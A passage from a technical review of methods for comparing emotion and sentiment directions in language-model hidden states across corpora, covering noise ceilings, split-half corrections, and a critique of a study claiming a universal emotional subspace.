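|---|---|
| Anger minus sadness | 0.5 |
| Joy minus fear | 0.5 |
| Fear minus sadness | −0.5 |
| Joy minus sadness | 0 |

Some pairs of real emotions are farther apart than others. In Russell and Mehrabian's human ratings, anger minus joy and fear minus joy have a cosine of 0.91, because both differences are mostly in valence. Anger minus fear and anger minus joy have a cosine of −0.26 in the same ratings, although both contrasts include anger.

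A researcher should therefore judge a matching cosine by how it compares with the mismatched ones. The ratio between them is more informative than the difference, because noise shrinks the difference. If noise lowers the matching cosine from 1 to 0.6, it also lowers a mismatched cosine from 0.5 to 0.3, so the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while the ratio stays at 2.

The mismatched cosines also have to come from different corpora. Within one corpus, anger minus fear and anger minus sadness use the same angry texts, so any peculiarity of those texts affects both contrasts. Even if the labels were random, the two contrasts would have an average cosine of about 0.5.

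### Angry and surprised voices

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) compares matching and mismatched directions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. The recordings came from ten speakers, with 800 clips for each of four emotions and 800 neutral clips. Kuli ran the clips through the model, averaged the hidden states from the last few frames of each, and subtracted the neutral average from each emotion's average. To get a scale for the cosines, Kuli computed every direction from five speakers and compared it with the directions from the other five.

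At layer 24, the angry direction had a cosine of 0.65 with the angry direction from the other speakers and 0.60 with the surprised one. The happy direction had a cosine of 0.60 with the happy direction from the other speakers and 0.59 with the surprised one. Only the sad direction was much closer to its counterpart than to any other emotion's direction, with a cosine 0.58 higher than the next highest.

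All four directions subtract neutral speech, which by itself makes them somewhat similar. If the emotions and neutral were equally far apart, the cosine between angry and surprised should be about half of 0.65, or 0.33. The measured cosine is 0.60, or 92% of 0.65, so anger and surprise must differ from neutral speech in largely the same way, plausibly because both voices are highly aroused.

The model nevertheless represents the two differently, since a probe at the same layer distinguished angry from surprised clips with 87.5% accuracy for speakers it had not trained on. The neutral baseline hides this difference, as it may have done in Jeong's vectors. Subtracting surprised from angry would cancel the part they share, but Kuli did not compare the resulting direction between speakers.

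The cosines between different emotions fell by roughly a third when Kuli split the speakers instead of using all ten for every direction. Kuli attributes the drop to speaker identity. But in the unsplit version, all four directions subtract the same neutral recordings, and whatever is peculiar to those recordings raises every cosine.

### The ceiling set by sampling error

Two researchers who draw different texts from the same corpus will get different contrasts. Each estimate equals the true contrast c plus an error:

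ĉ₁ = c + e₁ and ĉ₂ = c + e₂

The errors are independent and average zero, so the dot product of the two estimates averages ‖c‖², which is called V here. The squared length of each estimate averages V + E, where E is the expected squared length of the error. Dividing gives

expected cosine ≈ V / (V + E), with E = (s²_anger + s²_fear) / n

Here n is the number of texts per emotion, and s² is the variance among texts with the same emotion, summed over all entries of the hidden state.

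Suppose V is 4 and the two variances add up to 400, or about 0.05 per entry for each emotion across 4,096 entries. With 100 texts per emotion, E is 4 and the expected cosine is 0.5, even though both estimates are of the same true direction.

The problem is worse for a shorter contrast. In the human ratings, the squared length of anger minus joy is 3.4 times that of anger minus fear. If the ratio is the same in the model, as assumed in the table, V is 4 for anger minus joy and 1.17 for anger minus fear.

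| Texts per emotion | Anger minus joy | Anger minus fear |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With 100 texts per emotion, a difference in the length of the contrast vectors alone could easily lead a researcher to conclude that two corpora share a joy direction but differ on anger and fear.

The error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves the corresponding result for a difference of means in which one group is fixed and the other grows. If the groups differ in size, the smaller one dominates:

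E = s²_anger / n_anger + s²_fear / n_fear

If each emotion has a variance of 200 and V = 4, the expected cosine with 1,000 angry texts and 50 fearful ones is 0.49, no higher than with 100 texts of each.

Two corpora usually differ in both V and E. If r_A and r_B are the values of V/(V + E) in corpora A and B, and ρ is the cosine between their true contrasts, then

observed cosine ≈ ρ √(r_A r_B)

The square root is the ceiling, meaning the cosine to expect if the true contrasts are identical. The formula comes from early psychological testing, where it applies to correlations. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) measures how irrelevant context affects models' answers to individual questions, and uses the formula to interpret low correlations between models in these effects. On one benchmark, noise could lower a true correlation of 0.30 only to 0.22, so noise could not explain correlations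 near zero.

### The split-half correction

V and E are unknown, but a researcher can estimate r from the corpus itself. The first step is to divide the texts at random into two halves, compute the contrast in each, and take the cosine between them. This split-half cosine is too low, because each half has only n/2 texts and the error term is therefore 2E. The Spearman–Brown correction converts it to the full sample size:

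r = 2h / (1 + h)

where h is the split-half cosine. In the example with V = 4 and 100 texts per emotion, h is 4/(4 + 8) = 0.33, and the correction gives 0.5, as it should.

For example, if h is 0.5 in one corpus and 0.8 in another, the corrected values are 0.67 and 0.89, and the ceiling is √(0.67 × 0.89) = 0.77. Dividing an observed contrast cosine of 0.40 by this ceiling gives an estimated true cosine of 0.52.

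A single split is noisy, so it is better to average over many. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) averages the corrected values and sets a negative average to zero. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) avoids the Spearman–Brown step by splitting both sources and comparing only halves. For two corpora, A and B, this means dividing the typical cosine between a half of A and a half of B by the geometric mean of the two split-half cosines.

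Both methods assume that the errors in the two corpora are unrelated to each other and to the true contrasts. In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) compared sentiment directions from Hausa and Yoruba texts with directions from the same texts translated into English and back. The translated texts kept the peculiarities of the originals, so the errors were similar on both sides, and the cosine exceeded the supposed ceiling in all 15 comparisons. For Hausa in the E4B version of Gemma 4, it was 0.93 with a ceiling of 0.86.

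The correction is also unreliable when the split-half cosines are very low, because dividing by a small, uncertain number can produce almost any result. A negative split-half cosine leaves the ceiling undefined, and setting the ceiling to zero instead makes the division impossible.

### Splitting by topic

A split-half cosine can be high simply because random halves of one corpus share its biases. For example, if angry texts are mostly political in the whole corpus, they are mostly political in both halves.

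Said and colleagues made this harder by splitting their texts by topic. For each language they had 100 pairs of messages on 25 topics, each pair with one pleased and one annoyed message. They used ten topics to choose the layer and measured agreement on the other 15, keeping all pairs on the same topic in the same half. The table gives the ranges across four models for texts by native writers, using the hidden state of the last token.

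| Language | Split-half cosine | Probe accuracy at the same layer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.74–0.87 | 97–100% |
| Hausa | 0.59–0.76 | 77–87% |
| Yoruba | 0.10–0.40 | 63–74% |

A probe can therefore work moderately well even when the contrast direction is barely reproducible. The lowest Yoruba value, 0.10, becomes 0.18 after the Spearman–Brown correction. At that reliability, the cosine with a direction from another corpus could reach only about 0.43, even if the other corpus had no sampling error. A low cosine between Yoruba and English sentiment directions would thus be poor evidence that the model represents sentiment differently in the two languages.

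The same study supports using the difference of means for such comparisons. This method gave a higher split-half cosine than the weights of logistic probes in all 23 cases, for example 0.88 against 0.68 for English in Gemma 4 E4B. However, Said and colleagues had chosen the layers to suit the difference of means, so the comparison somewhat favours it.

A high split-half cosine can still come from something other than sentiment, such as message length. In AfroLlama, one of the four models, the Yoruba sentiment direction computed by averaging over tokens at layer 2 had a split-half cosine of 0.94, but its absolute cosine with a direction separating long messages from short ones was 0.997. The researchers therefore accepted only layers where the absolute cosine with the length direction was below 0.15.

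### Noise in the text and image contrasts

We can use these formulas to check whether sampling error explains the low agreement between text and images in two of the models that Zeng and colleagues studied. Their split-half cosines were at least 0.91 for all contrasts except the emotion and left–right contrasts from images in Emu3.5 and Liquid, where they ranged from 0.45 to 0.84.

In the worst case, the split-half cosines are 0.45 and 0.91. Correction raises them to 0.62 and 0.95, so the ceiling is still about 0.77. With that ceiling, the corrected happy-minus-sad cosine would be 0.12 instead of 0.09 in Emu3.5, and 0.03 instead of 0.02 in Liquid. In UniAR, the correction raises the cosine from 0.47 to at most 0.49. Sampling error therefore explains very little of the difference between the models.

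The sentences all filled one template with different subjects, so the high split-half values for text measure only how consistent the direction is within that template. Sentences of another kind could give a different direction.

### How many pairs a stable direction needs

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested how quickly a direction stabilises as the sample grows. He used layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, he computed a reference direction from 500 pairs, then drew 25 random subsets of each size from 15 to 150 pairs and took the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Directions tended to converge faster in datasets whose individual pairs pointed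 in similar directions.

These values overstate the agreement between independent samples, because every subset was part of the 500 pairs behind the reference. If S is the variance of the pair differences, summed over all entries, the expected cosine between a subset of m pairs and the full set of N is

√((V + S/N) / (V + S/m))

If there were no true direction, V would be 0 and the cosine would be √(m/N), which is 0.45 for 100 of 500 pairs. The formula can be used to convert the reported values into the values they imply for two separate samples of the same size.

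| Pairs in the subset | Cosine with the reference | Implied cosine between independent samples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 150 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Emotion corpora probably need more texts than this. Each of Braun's pairs was one question with two different answers, and the hidden state came from the answer token, so little else varied within a pair. Angry and fearful Reddit comments differ in much more than emotion, which makes E much larger.

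### A procedure for comparing two corpora

A researcher who wants to know whether two corpora share an anger-minus-fear direction could proceed as follows:

1. Run both corpora through the same model with the same prompt, pooling method and layer. Choose the layer with texts that play no further part, and report all these settings.
2. Compute each contrast from the unscaled centroids. Report the number of texts per emotion, the length of each contrast, their cosine, and the cosine at neighbouring layers.
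3. Shuffle the labels at least 1,000 times, independently in each corpus and within topics where possible. Report the mean and 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines and the p-value, and repeat the test with dot products.
4. Compare every contrast in one corpus with every contrast in the other, and report the whole table, including the mismatched pairs.
5. Split each corpus in half about 100 times, by topic, author or source if these are known. Report the average split-half cosines, the ceiling, and the contrast cosine before and after correction.
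6. Repeat the comparison with one topic or author left out at a time, and use the variation to give an interval for the cosine.
7. Report the cosine of each contrast with directions for text length and for the main topics.

The meaning of a contrast cosine of 0.4 depends on the ceiling, which is the highest cosine identical directions could produce, and on the cosines between contrasts that share only one emotion. If the ceiling were 0.45, a cosine of 0.4 would be almost as high as possible. Cosines near 0.2 for the contrasts that share one emotion would then suggest that the corpora agree on the specific contrast, but if those cosines were also about 0.4, the corpora would share something broader, such as valence. If the ceiling were 0.95, the true cosine would be about 0.42, and only 18% of one contrast's squared length would lie along the other.

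## Eight human-written corpora compared with synthetic text

Reichman and colleagues compared eight human-written corpora with one synthetic corpus in five language models and concluded that the models represent emotion in much the same way across all nine corpora. They call this "a universal emotional subspace" in the abstract of their ICLR 2026 paper. They found high cosine similarities between the centroids of matching emotions, but larger disagreements in the distances between texts. They do not report cosines between contrasts such as anger minus fear, so their results do not show whether the models separate these two emotions in the same way in every corpus.

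### The reference texts and the corpora

The synthetic corpus is the set of rewritten neutral sentences described earlier. It has nine labels: anger, disgust, envy, excitement, fear, happy, neutral, sad and surprise. The researchers used this corpus as a reference and tested their claims on the human-written corpora.

| Corpus | Language | Texts | Words per sentence | Sentences per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
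| Synthetic reference | English | rewritten neutral sentences | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| GoEmotions | English | Reddit comments | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| CARER | English | tweets | 18.3 | 1.1 |
| SemEval-2007 | English | news headlines | 6.3 | 1.0 |
| EmoEvent | English | tweets | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| EmoEvent | Spanish | tweets | 11.4 | 2.4 |
| Emotions in Drama | German | plays from the 18th and 19th centuries | 8.5 | 2.1 |
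| MultiEmotions-It | Italian | YouTube and Facebook comments | 9.3 | 2.1 |
| EmoTextToKids | French | news and encyclopedia texts for children | 16.2 | 1.2 |
| Bhaav | Hindi | short stories | not measured | not measured |

Reichman and colleagues analysed the English and Spanish parts of EmoEvent separately, so there are nine sets of results for the eight corpora. The corpora cover six languages, although the abstract gives the number as five. The researchers may have left English out of the count.

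The corpora also differ in text length and emotion labels. A typical synthetic text has about 53 words, while a typical headline has six or seven. GoEmotions has about three times as many emotion labels as the synthetic corpus. How the two lists are matched affects the centroids, but the researchers do not explain how they did it.

Comparing every corpus only with the synthetic text gives less information about how similar the human-written corpora are to one another. If the anger centroids from Reddit and from German plays each have a cosine of 0.9 with the synthetic one, their cosine with each other could still be as low as 0.62.

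### Centroid cosines in five models

The five models are Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2, each in base and instruct versions, and Ministral 8B. For each emotion, Reichman and colleagues computed the centroid cosine between each human-written corpus and the synthetic one, then averaged it over layers.

| Model | English corpora | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.93 | 0.94 |
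| OLMo 2, base | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.94 | 0.93 |

The researchers interpret these values as evidence that the models encode emotion consistently across corpora, and almost as consistently outside English. They also conclude that instruction tuning makes the emotion directions from different corpora more similar, since both instruct models have higher cosines than their base versions.

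The averages combine layers that may behave very differently. For the base version of Llama on English corpora, the reported spread around the average is 0.13, so some of the averaged values must be well below 0.84. Averaging over the whole model also gives the first layers as much weight as the middle ones, where emotions tend to be clearest.

### Whether the centroids were centred

The interpretation of these cosines depends on whether the researchers subtracted an average first. Reichman and colleagues describe centring for the step that extracts principal components, but not for the cosines. They write only that they compared each corpus's "centroid vector" with its synthetic counterpart. Three procedures would fit this description, and they lead to different conclusions:

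- With no centring, the part of the hidden state that all texts share can produce high cosines by itself. If the remaining parts of two centroids are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine is 0.83 when the shared part is 2.2 times as long as each remainder, and 0.94 when it is 4 times as long.
- If the researchers subtracted the synthetic average from every corpus, each human-written centroid would still contain its corpus offset. The synthetic emotion vectors add up to zero, so one offset cannot point in the same direction as all nine. A large offset would lower the average cosine, and values around 0.9 would be impressive.
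- If they subtracted each corpus's own average, the cosines would compare emotion vectors. Values around 0.9 would then be strong evidence that corpora share an arrangement of emotions, though small differences such as anger minus fear could still disagree.

The most natural reading is that the vectors were not centred, and this also fits the results best. Eighteenth-century German plays and English tweets have little in common, yet the non-English cosines are nearly as high as the English ones. This would be surprising for emotion vectors, which also contain sampling error. Said and colleagues found cosines of only 0.74–0.87 between sentiment directions from two halves of the same English corpus, although they used far fewer texts.

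Llama's tokenizer could add to the shared part. By default it puts the same start marker before every text, and because attention doesn't let later tokens affect earlier ones, the marker's hidden state is the same in every text. Reichman and colleagues do not say whether their averages include the marker. If the averages do include it, every centroid contains the same vector, which has more weight in a headline than in a synthetic text eight times as long.

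Without centring, the higher cosines in the instruct models would also be hard to interpret. In Llama, the rise from 0.84 to 0.93 could mean that the emotion parts became more similar, or that they stayed the same while the shared part became about 60% longer.

### The missing test of contrasts

Reichman and colleagues report no contrast cosine for any pair of emotions in the main text or the appendices, although they had computed the centroids needed to calculate one.

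High centroid cosines cannot replace a comparison of contrasts, as the worked cases showed. The study also gives no cosines between mismatched emotions, such as anger on Reddit and fear in the synthetic texts. If those were also about 0.93 in the instruct version of Llama, the cosines between matching emotions would contain almost no information about emotion.

The component analysis has the same gap, because anger and fear are at the same end of the first component. A corpus could therefore match the reference on that component without matching it on the difference between anger and fear.

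### Fitting one corpus to the other

Reichman and colleagues also tested whether a linear transformation could turn the hidden states from a human-written corpus into those from the synthetic one. They chose the matrix W that minimises

‖YW − X‖²

where each row of Y is the vector for a human-written text and the corresponding row of X is the vector for a synthetic text. They then reported the mean squared error that remained. A lower error means that the transformed human-written vectors are closer to the synthetic ones.

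The average error fell from 1.81 in the base version of Llama to about 0.9 in the instruct version, and from about 1.9 to 1.0 in OLMo 2. It was about 1.7 in Ministral. The scale of these errors depends on the size of the entries in the hidden states, which differs between models and layers. An error of 0.9 would be small if the synthetic vectors had a variance of 10 per entry, but if the variance were also 0.9, a transformation that always returned the average synthetic vector would do just as well. The researchers do not report the variance, so the lower error after instruction tuning could reflect smaller hidden states.

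A Reddit comment also has no natural counterpart among the synthetic texts. The researchers paired texts by emotion label, so an angry comment about football may be paired with an angry sentence about taxes. A transformation can't predict the subject of the synthetic sentence from the comment, so at best its output approaches the average for angry sentences.

Because W can rotate the space, a perfect regression fit would show that one corpus's arrangement can be converted into the other's, but not that the two corpora use the same directions. In the earlier example, the contrasts in corpora A and B were (0, 3, −2) and (0, 2, 3). These are perpendicular, yet a quarter turn of the last two entries converts the second into the first with no error.

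### Stress and distortion

The next measures concern distances between texts. Let D_ij be the distance between the vectors for texts i and j in one corpus, and D′_ij the distance between the corresponding texts in the other. Reichman and colleagues define Stress-2 as

Stress-2 = Σ (D_ij − D′_ij)² / Σ D_ij²

Stress-2 is 0 when all distances match. Its square root gives the typical mismatch relative to the distances, so a Stress-2 of 0.15 means a typical mismatch of about 39%, and 0.60 means about 77%.

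Average distortion is the mean of the ratios between the distances:

ρ_ij = D_ij(human) / (D_ij(synthetic) + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and lower ratios mean the human-written texts lie closer together than the synthetic ones. But an average of 1 can hide large differences, because ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 also average to 1.

| Model | Stress-2, English | Stress-2, other | Average distortion, English | Average distortion, other | Corpora with high distortion |
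|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1 of 9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 4 of 9 |
| OLMo 2, base | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.46 | 1.35 | 0 of 9 |
| OLMo 2, instruct | 0.32 | 0.43 | 47% of layers | 51% of layers | 9 of 9 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 4 of 9 |

For corpora with very high distortion, the researchers replaced the value with the percentage of layers above a cutoff and left these corpora out of the averages. For example, the average of 0.78 for the instruct version of Llama covers only two of the four English corpora, headlines (0.52) and EmoEvent tweets (1.04). It excludes GoEmotions, which had high distortion in 71% of layers, and CARER, which had high distortion in 40%.

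Individual distances also vary considerably around their averages. In the appendix's results for the base version of Llama, the ratios divided by their mean have a variance between 0.12 and 0.18 in seven of the eight corpora with reported values, so the ratios typically differ from their mean by 35–42%.

Reichman and colleagues conclude that the corpora share the overall direction of emotions but that the distances between emotions are warped, and they limit their claim to direction. They report the most severe warping in the instruct version of OLMo 2, and suggest that instruction tuning improved the overall alignment but damaged the local arrangement. In one passage they describe this version as having higher stress than the base model, but the values they report are lower.

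### What the distances can show about emotions

It is unclear whether these measures include distances between different emotions. Reichman and colleagues describe their pairs as vectors from different datasets with the same emotion label. Read literally, this means comparing the distance between two angry comments with the distance between two angry synthetic sentences. The result would depend on how widely angry texts are scattered and would not include the distance from anger to fear. That reading conflicts with the researchers' interpretation of the measures as tests of how well the corpora preserve relations among emotions.

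Matching texts by label alone also produces stress even when the corpora do not differ. Suppose two samples come from the same collection, and the distances within each have a standard deviation of 28% of their mean. If the pairs of texts are matched arbitrarily, Stress-2 is about 0.15, the same as the value for the base version of Llama on English corpora. The researchers do not report the same measures between two halves of one corpus, which would show how much stress to expect from identical sources.

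Stress rose when the researchers kept only the 50 leading components of the synthetic corpus, which they treat as the emotional subspace. It rose from 0.17 to 0.35 in base Llama and from 0.60 to 0.68 in base OLMo 2. They attribute the increase to compression and write that it was largest in OLMo, although their averages show a larger increase in Llama.

Average distortion in the base version of Llama fell at the same time, from 0.97 to 0.60. Within the 50 components, human-written texts were therefore much closer together than synthetic ones. One would expect this if the components capture most of the variation in the synthetic corpus but miss much of the variation in human writing. If so, some of the agreement in the full space may come from parts of the hidden state unrelated to emotion.

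### Why OLMo 2 has low stress and extreme distortion

A few pairs of nearly identical texts can produce extreme distortion without raising stress much. Suppose nine of ten distances are 10 in both corpora. The tenth is 10 in the human-written corpus but 0.01 in the synthetic one, because two synthetic texts are almost the same. The tenth ratio is then 1,000, which raises the average distortion to about 101, while Stress-2 is only about 0.1.

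For the instruct version of OLMo 2, the published average distortion in the 50-component space is 882, with a spread of 3,055. The appendix also reports an ℓ2-distortion of about 482,000. This measure closely matches the root mean square of the ratios wherever the values are moderate, and the root mean square can exceed the average by this much only if a very small number of ratios are enormous.

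Duplicate or nearly duplicate texts would explain this better than a general warping of emotions, though they would not explain why the same synthetic texts caused problems only in some models and corpora. The base version of OLMo 2 gives better evidence of real disagreement, since its Stress-2 is about 0.6 without any extreme distortion.

### Mathematics problems as a control

For comparison, Reichman and colleagues used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They expected it to fit the emotional subspace poorly because it contains little emotion. They tested it only in the instruct version of Llama.

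| | Stress-2 | Average distortion |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.284 | 29.06 |
| News headlines | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| German drama | 0.29 | above the cutoff in 71% of layers |
| Other emotion corpora | 0.17–0.25 | 1.00–1.04 where reported |

The stress values do not distinguish mathematics problems from emotional text. The mathematics problems in GSM8K have lower stress than headlines and about the same stress as German drama. A Stress-2 of 0.29 therefore does not show that a corpus agrees with the synthetic corpus about emotion, since mathematics problems would also meet that standard.

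The researchers rely on the other result, an average distortion of 29, which is far outside the range of 0.52 to 1.04 for only five of the nine emotional corpora. The comparison omits the other four, which exceeded the cutoff in 40–71% of layers.

The figure of 29 also appears to come from very few pairs. GSM8K's ℓ2-distortion is about 135,000. If nearly all the ratios were around 1, one ratio of about 650 million in every 23 million pairs would produce both numbers. GSM8K's training set has about 7,500 problems, which form 28 million pairs, so a single pair with almost no distance in the reference could be responsible. This estimate is rough because the published values are averages over layers, but an average that one pair can change from 1 to 29 is poor evidence that mathematics problems are misaligned with emotion.

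Reichman and colleagues do not report a centroid cosine for GSM8K, which would have been the most useful control. If the centroids are uncentred, the average vector for mathematics problems could easily have a cosine of 0.9 with the synthetic anger centroid, and the cosines of 0.83 to 0.94 for emotional corpora would then be unremarkable. A much lower value for GSM8K, such as 0.3, would have ruled out this simple objection, but all emotional text might still share features that mathematics problems lack.

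### Probes tested on human-written text

The probes provide better evidence for shared directions. Reichman and colleagues projected the hidden states onto the synthetic emotional subspace, trained linear classifiers and tested them on the human-written corpora. They say that the probes generalise from one domain to others, which suggests that the training data was the synthetic texts. Such a probe can succeed only if human-written texts with different emotions also differ along the directions it learned, because the part of the hidden states that all texts share cannot distinguish one emotion from another.

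| Corpus | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | OLMo 2, base | OLMo 2, instruct | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| CARER | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Headlines | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| EmoEvent, English | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| EmoEvent, Spanish | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Hindi stories | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
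| German drama | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Italian comments | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| French children's texts | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

Random guessing among nine labels would give an accuracy of about 0.11, so most of these accuracies are well above chance. Even the instruct version of OLMo 2, which shows extreme distortion, has accuracies of 0.43 to 0.65 on the corpora other than EmoEvent.

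The EmoEvent results match chance exactly in four of the five models and in both languages. An error in the labels or the evaluation seems a more likely cause than a failure of these models to represent the emotions in the tweets. The base version of Llama reaches 0.55 and 0.50 on the same corpus, and the instruct version reaches 0.58 on the other collection of English tweets. Reichman and colleagues do not discuss the result. Leaving EmoEvent out raises the average accuracy of the four models to between 0.51 and 0.56, so the published averages understate how well the probes work on the other corpora.

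The instruct version of Llama has an average centroid cosine of 0.93 over four English corpora, including EmoEvent. No cosine can exceed 1, so if the corpora are weighted equally, as in the probe averages, EmoEvent's must be at least 0.72. The probe fails on EmoEvent, so either the centroid cosine is high in a corpus where the probe detects no emotion, or the labels are wrong. If the centroids were also computed from wrong labels, even mismatched emotions have a cosine of at least 0.72.

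Random guessing is an easy baseline to beat, however, because emotion labels are rarely equally common. If half of a corpus is labeled neutral, always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 0.5. The researchers do not report how often the most common label occurs in each corpus.

The probes could also do fairly well without separating anger from fear. A probe that could only sort texts into pleasant, unpleasant and neutral, and guessed randomly within each group, would have an accuracy of 0.33 on nine equally common labels. An accuracy of 0.45 or 0.55 requires somewhat more information, unless some labels are more common than others. A table of which emotions the probes confuse would show whether they separate angry texts from fearful ones.

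### The case for a universal structure

Reichman and colleagues defend their conclusion partly by noting how much the corpora vary. Average sentence length ranges from 6 words in headlines to 18 in one of the tweet collections, and the corpora also differ in vocabulary and readability. They argue that such different texts would not align with the same synthetic corpus if the hidden states mainly reflected writing style.

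The variety of styles in the corpora is a good answer to the objection that they agree because they are written alike. However, anisotropy could still explain the agreement, because the component shared by all hidden states is present whatever the style. Agreement across styles is therefore evidence for a common emotional structure only when the measure used depends on emotion, which is true of the probes but mostly not of uncentred centroids.

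The researchers also limit their claim to languages and styles that are reasonably common in a model's training data. They expect somewhat more distortion in Hindi and in old German plays, though they note that the probes still perform above chance on both. The evidence for worse results on these texts is mixed. In the instruct version of OLMo 2, Hindi stories have high distortion in 78% of layers, more than any other corpus. But in the instruct version of Llama, the same stories have an average distortion of 1.02 and a probe accuracy of 0.55, close to the results for French.

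The researchers' steering module, which changes the emotion a model assigns to a text, also worked on most of the corpora. They trained it separately for each target emotion, using a network that could learn a different shift for each text, so it could work even if the corpora don't all share one fixed direction.

The best support for the claim of universality is therefore that the probes transfer. This makes it likely that the models draw some of the same emotional distinctions across these corpora, probably including the one between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The study did not test whether this also holds for the narrower distinction between anger and fear.

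## Sentiment, generated stories and other languages

Several other studies, mostly of sentiment, have extracted a direction from one source and tested it on another. As Reichman and colleagues did with their probes, most of these studies tested a readout, meaning a score or classifier computed from hidden states. A readout can work on a new corpus even if a direction extracted from that corpus would be different.

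### Readouts and directions

Suppose u is a direction of length 1 from corpus A, and c is the anger-minus-fear contrast in corpus B. Projecting the texts in B onto u separates angry from fearful texts by

d = (u · c) / √(uᵀΣu)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of B's texts with the same emotion. The numerator is the gap between the two average scores, and the denominator is the typical spread of scores within one emotion. The cosine between u and c ignores this spread.

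If B's contrast is c = (1, 4), and the two entries are uncorrelated with variances of 0.04 and 16, the direction u = (1, 0) has a cosine of only 0.24 with c. Yet mean scores along u differ by 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, so d is 5. If the scores are normally distributed, a random angry text scores higher than a random fearful one more than 99.9% of the time. Using c itself as the direction gives a cosine of 1, but the angry text scores higher only 77% of the time because c lies mostly along the noisy second entry.

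A readout can also fail when the directions agree, because the corpus offset adds the same amount to every score in B. The texts in B keep the same ranking, but a classifier that uses the cut-off from A may label all of them angry.

### From template reviews to real ones

Tigges and colleagues extracted their sentiment direction from one-line film reviews built from one template, with positive or negative words in the gaps. They computed it with five methods, including the difference of means and a logistic probe. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, and the researchers regard them as noisy versions of a single direction. But all five methods used the same adjectives, so this agreement doesn't show whether a second corpus would give a similar direction.

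They tested the directions on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains real one-sentence film reviews. They replaced a review's reading along the direction with the reading from a review of the opposite sentiment, then checked whether the model's answer flipped between positive and negative. The table gives the share of answers that flipped in Pythia-1.4B, at the best layer for each method. Distributed alignment search looks for the direction with the largest effect on the answer.

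| Direction | Template reviews | Real reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 81.8% | 17.4% |
| Logistic probe | 86.4% | 16.8% |
| Distributed alignment search | 100% | 53.5% |
| Random | 0% | 0.6% |

The direction still had an effect on the real reviews, but a much smaller one, even though both datasets were English film reviews. Part of the drop may come from the texts, since a real review can spread its verdict over many words. The researchers did not extract a second direction from the real reviews, so the test doesn't show whether the two datasets would have produced similar directions.

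They also applied the directions to random web text in GPT-2 small and had GPT-4 judge the sentiment of the tokens with the most extreme readings. For the difference-of-means direction, GPT-4's judgement matched the reading 80% of the time. These readings came from the first layer, so the test mostly shows that the direction distinguishes positive words from negative ones.

*Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. It uses paired texts that describe the same event with positive or negative sentiment, and varies how the sentiment is used. It then tests whether the difference between the positive and negative versions changes systematically with usage, beyond a shared direction.

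### Emotion vectors and sentiment directions

*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* compared directions across corpora and tested a readout in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The researchers built a valence direction from GoEmotions by averaging the vectors for joy, love, excitement and gratitude and subtracting the average for sadness, anger, fear and disgust. They then computed sentiment directions, positive texts minus negative ones, from film reviews (SST-2) and tweets (TweetEval).

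They made each comparison twice, before and after removing the main component of neutral text from the emotion vectors. In both models, one component accounted for over 99% of the variance among neutral comments, so this correction removed only one direction. For the readout, they projected each text onto the eight emotion vectors and trained a probe to predict its sentiment from the eight scores.

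| Model and sentiment corpus | Cosine before | Cosine after | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, film reviews | 0.04 | 0.60 | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| 3B, film reviews | 0.23 | 0.55 | 79.1% | 78.2% |
| 0.5B, tweets | 0.08 | 0.72 | 88.7% | 88.0% |
| 3B, tweets | 0.17 | 0.66 | 90.7% | 90.1% |

The correction raised the cosines steeply but hardly changed the accuracies, because the probe could already cancel the unwanted component by weighting the eight scores. Both before and after the correction, the space spanned by the emotion vectors contained 41–67% of the squared length of the sentiment directions, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size.

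The raw cosines were low because the removed component made up most of the valence direction. If the sentiment direction had no part along that component, the cosine before removal divided by the cosine after would equal the fraction of the valence direction's length that remained. In the 0.5B model this ratio is 0.07 with film reviews and 0.11 with tweets, so the component accounted for about 99% of the squared length. The two ratios would be equal if the assumption were exact, but they differ, so it holds only roughly.

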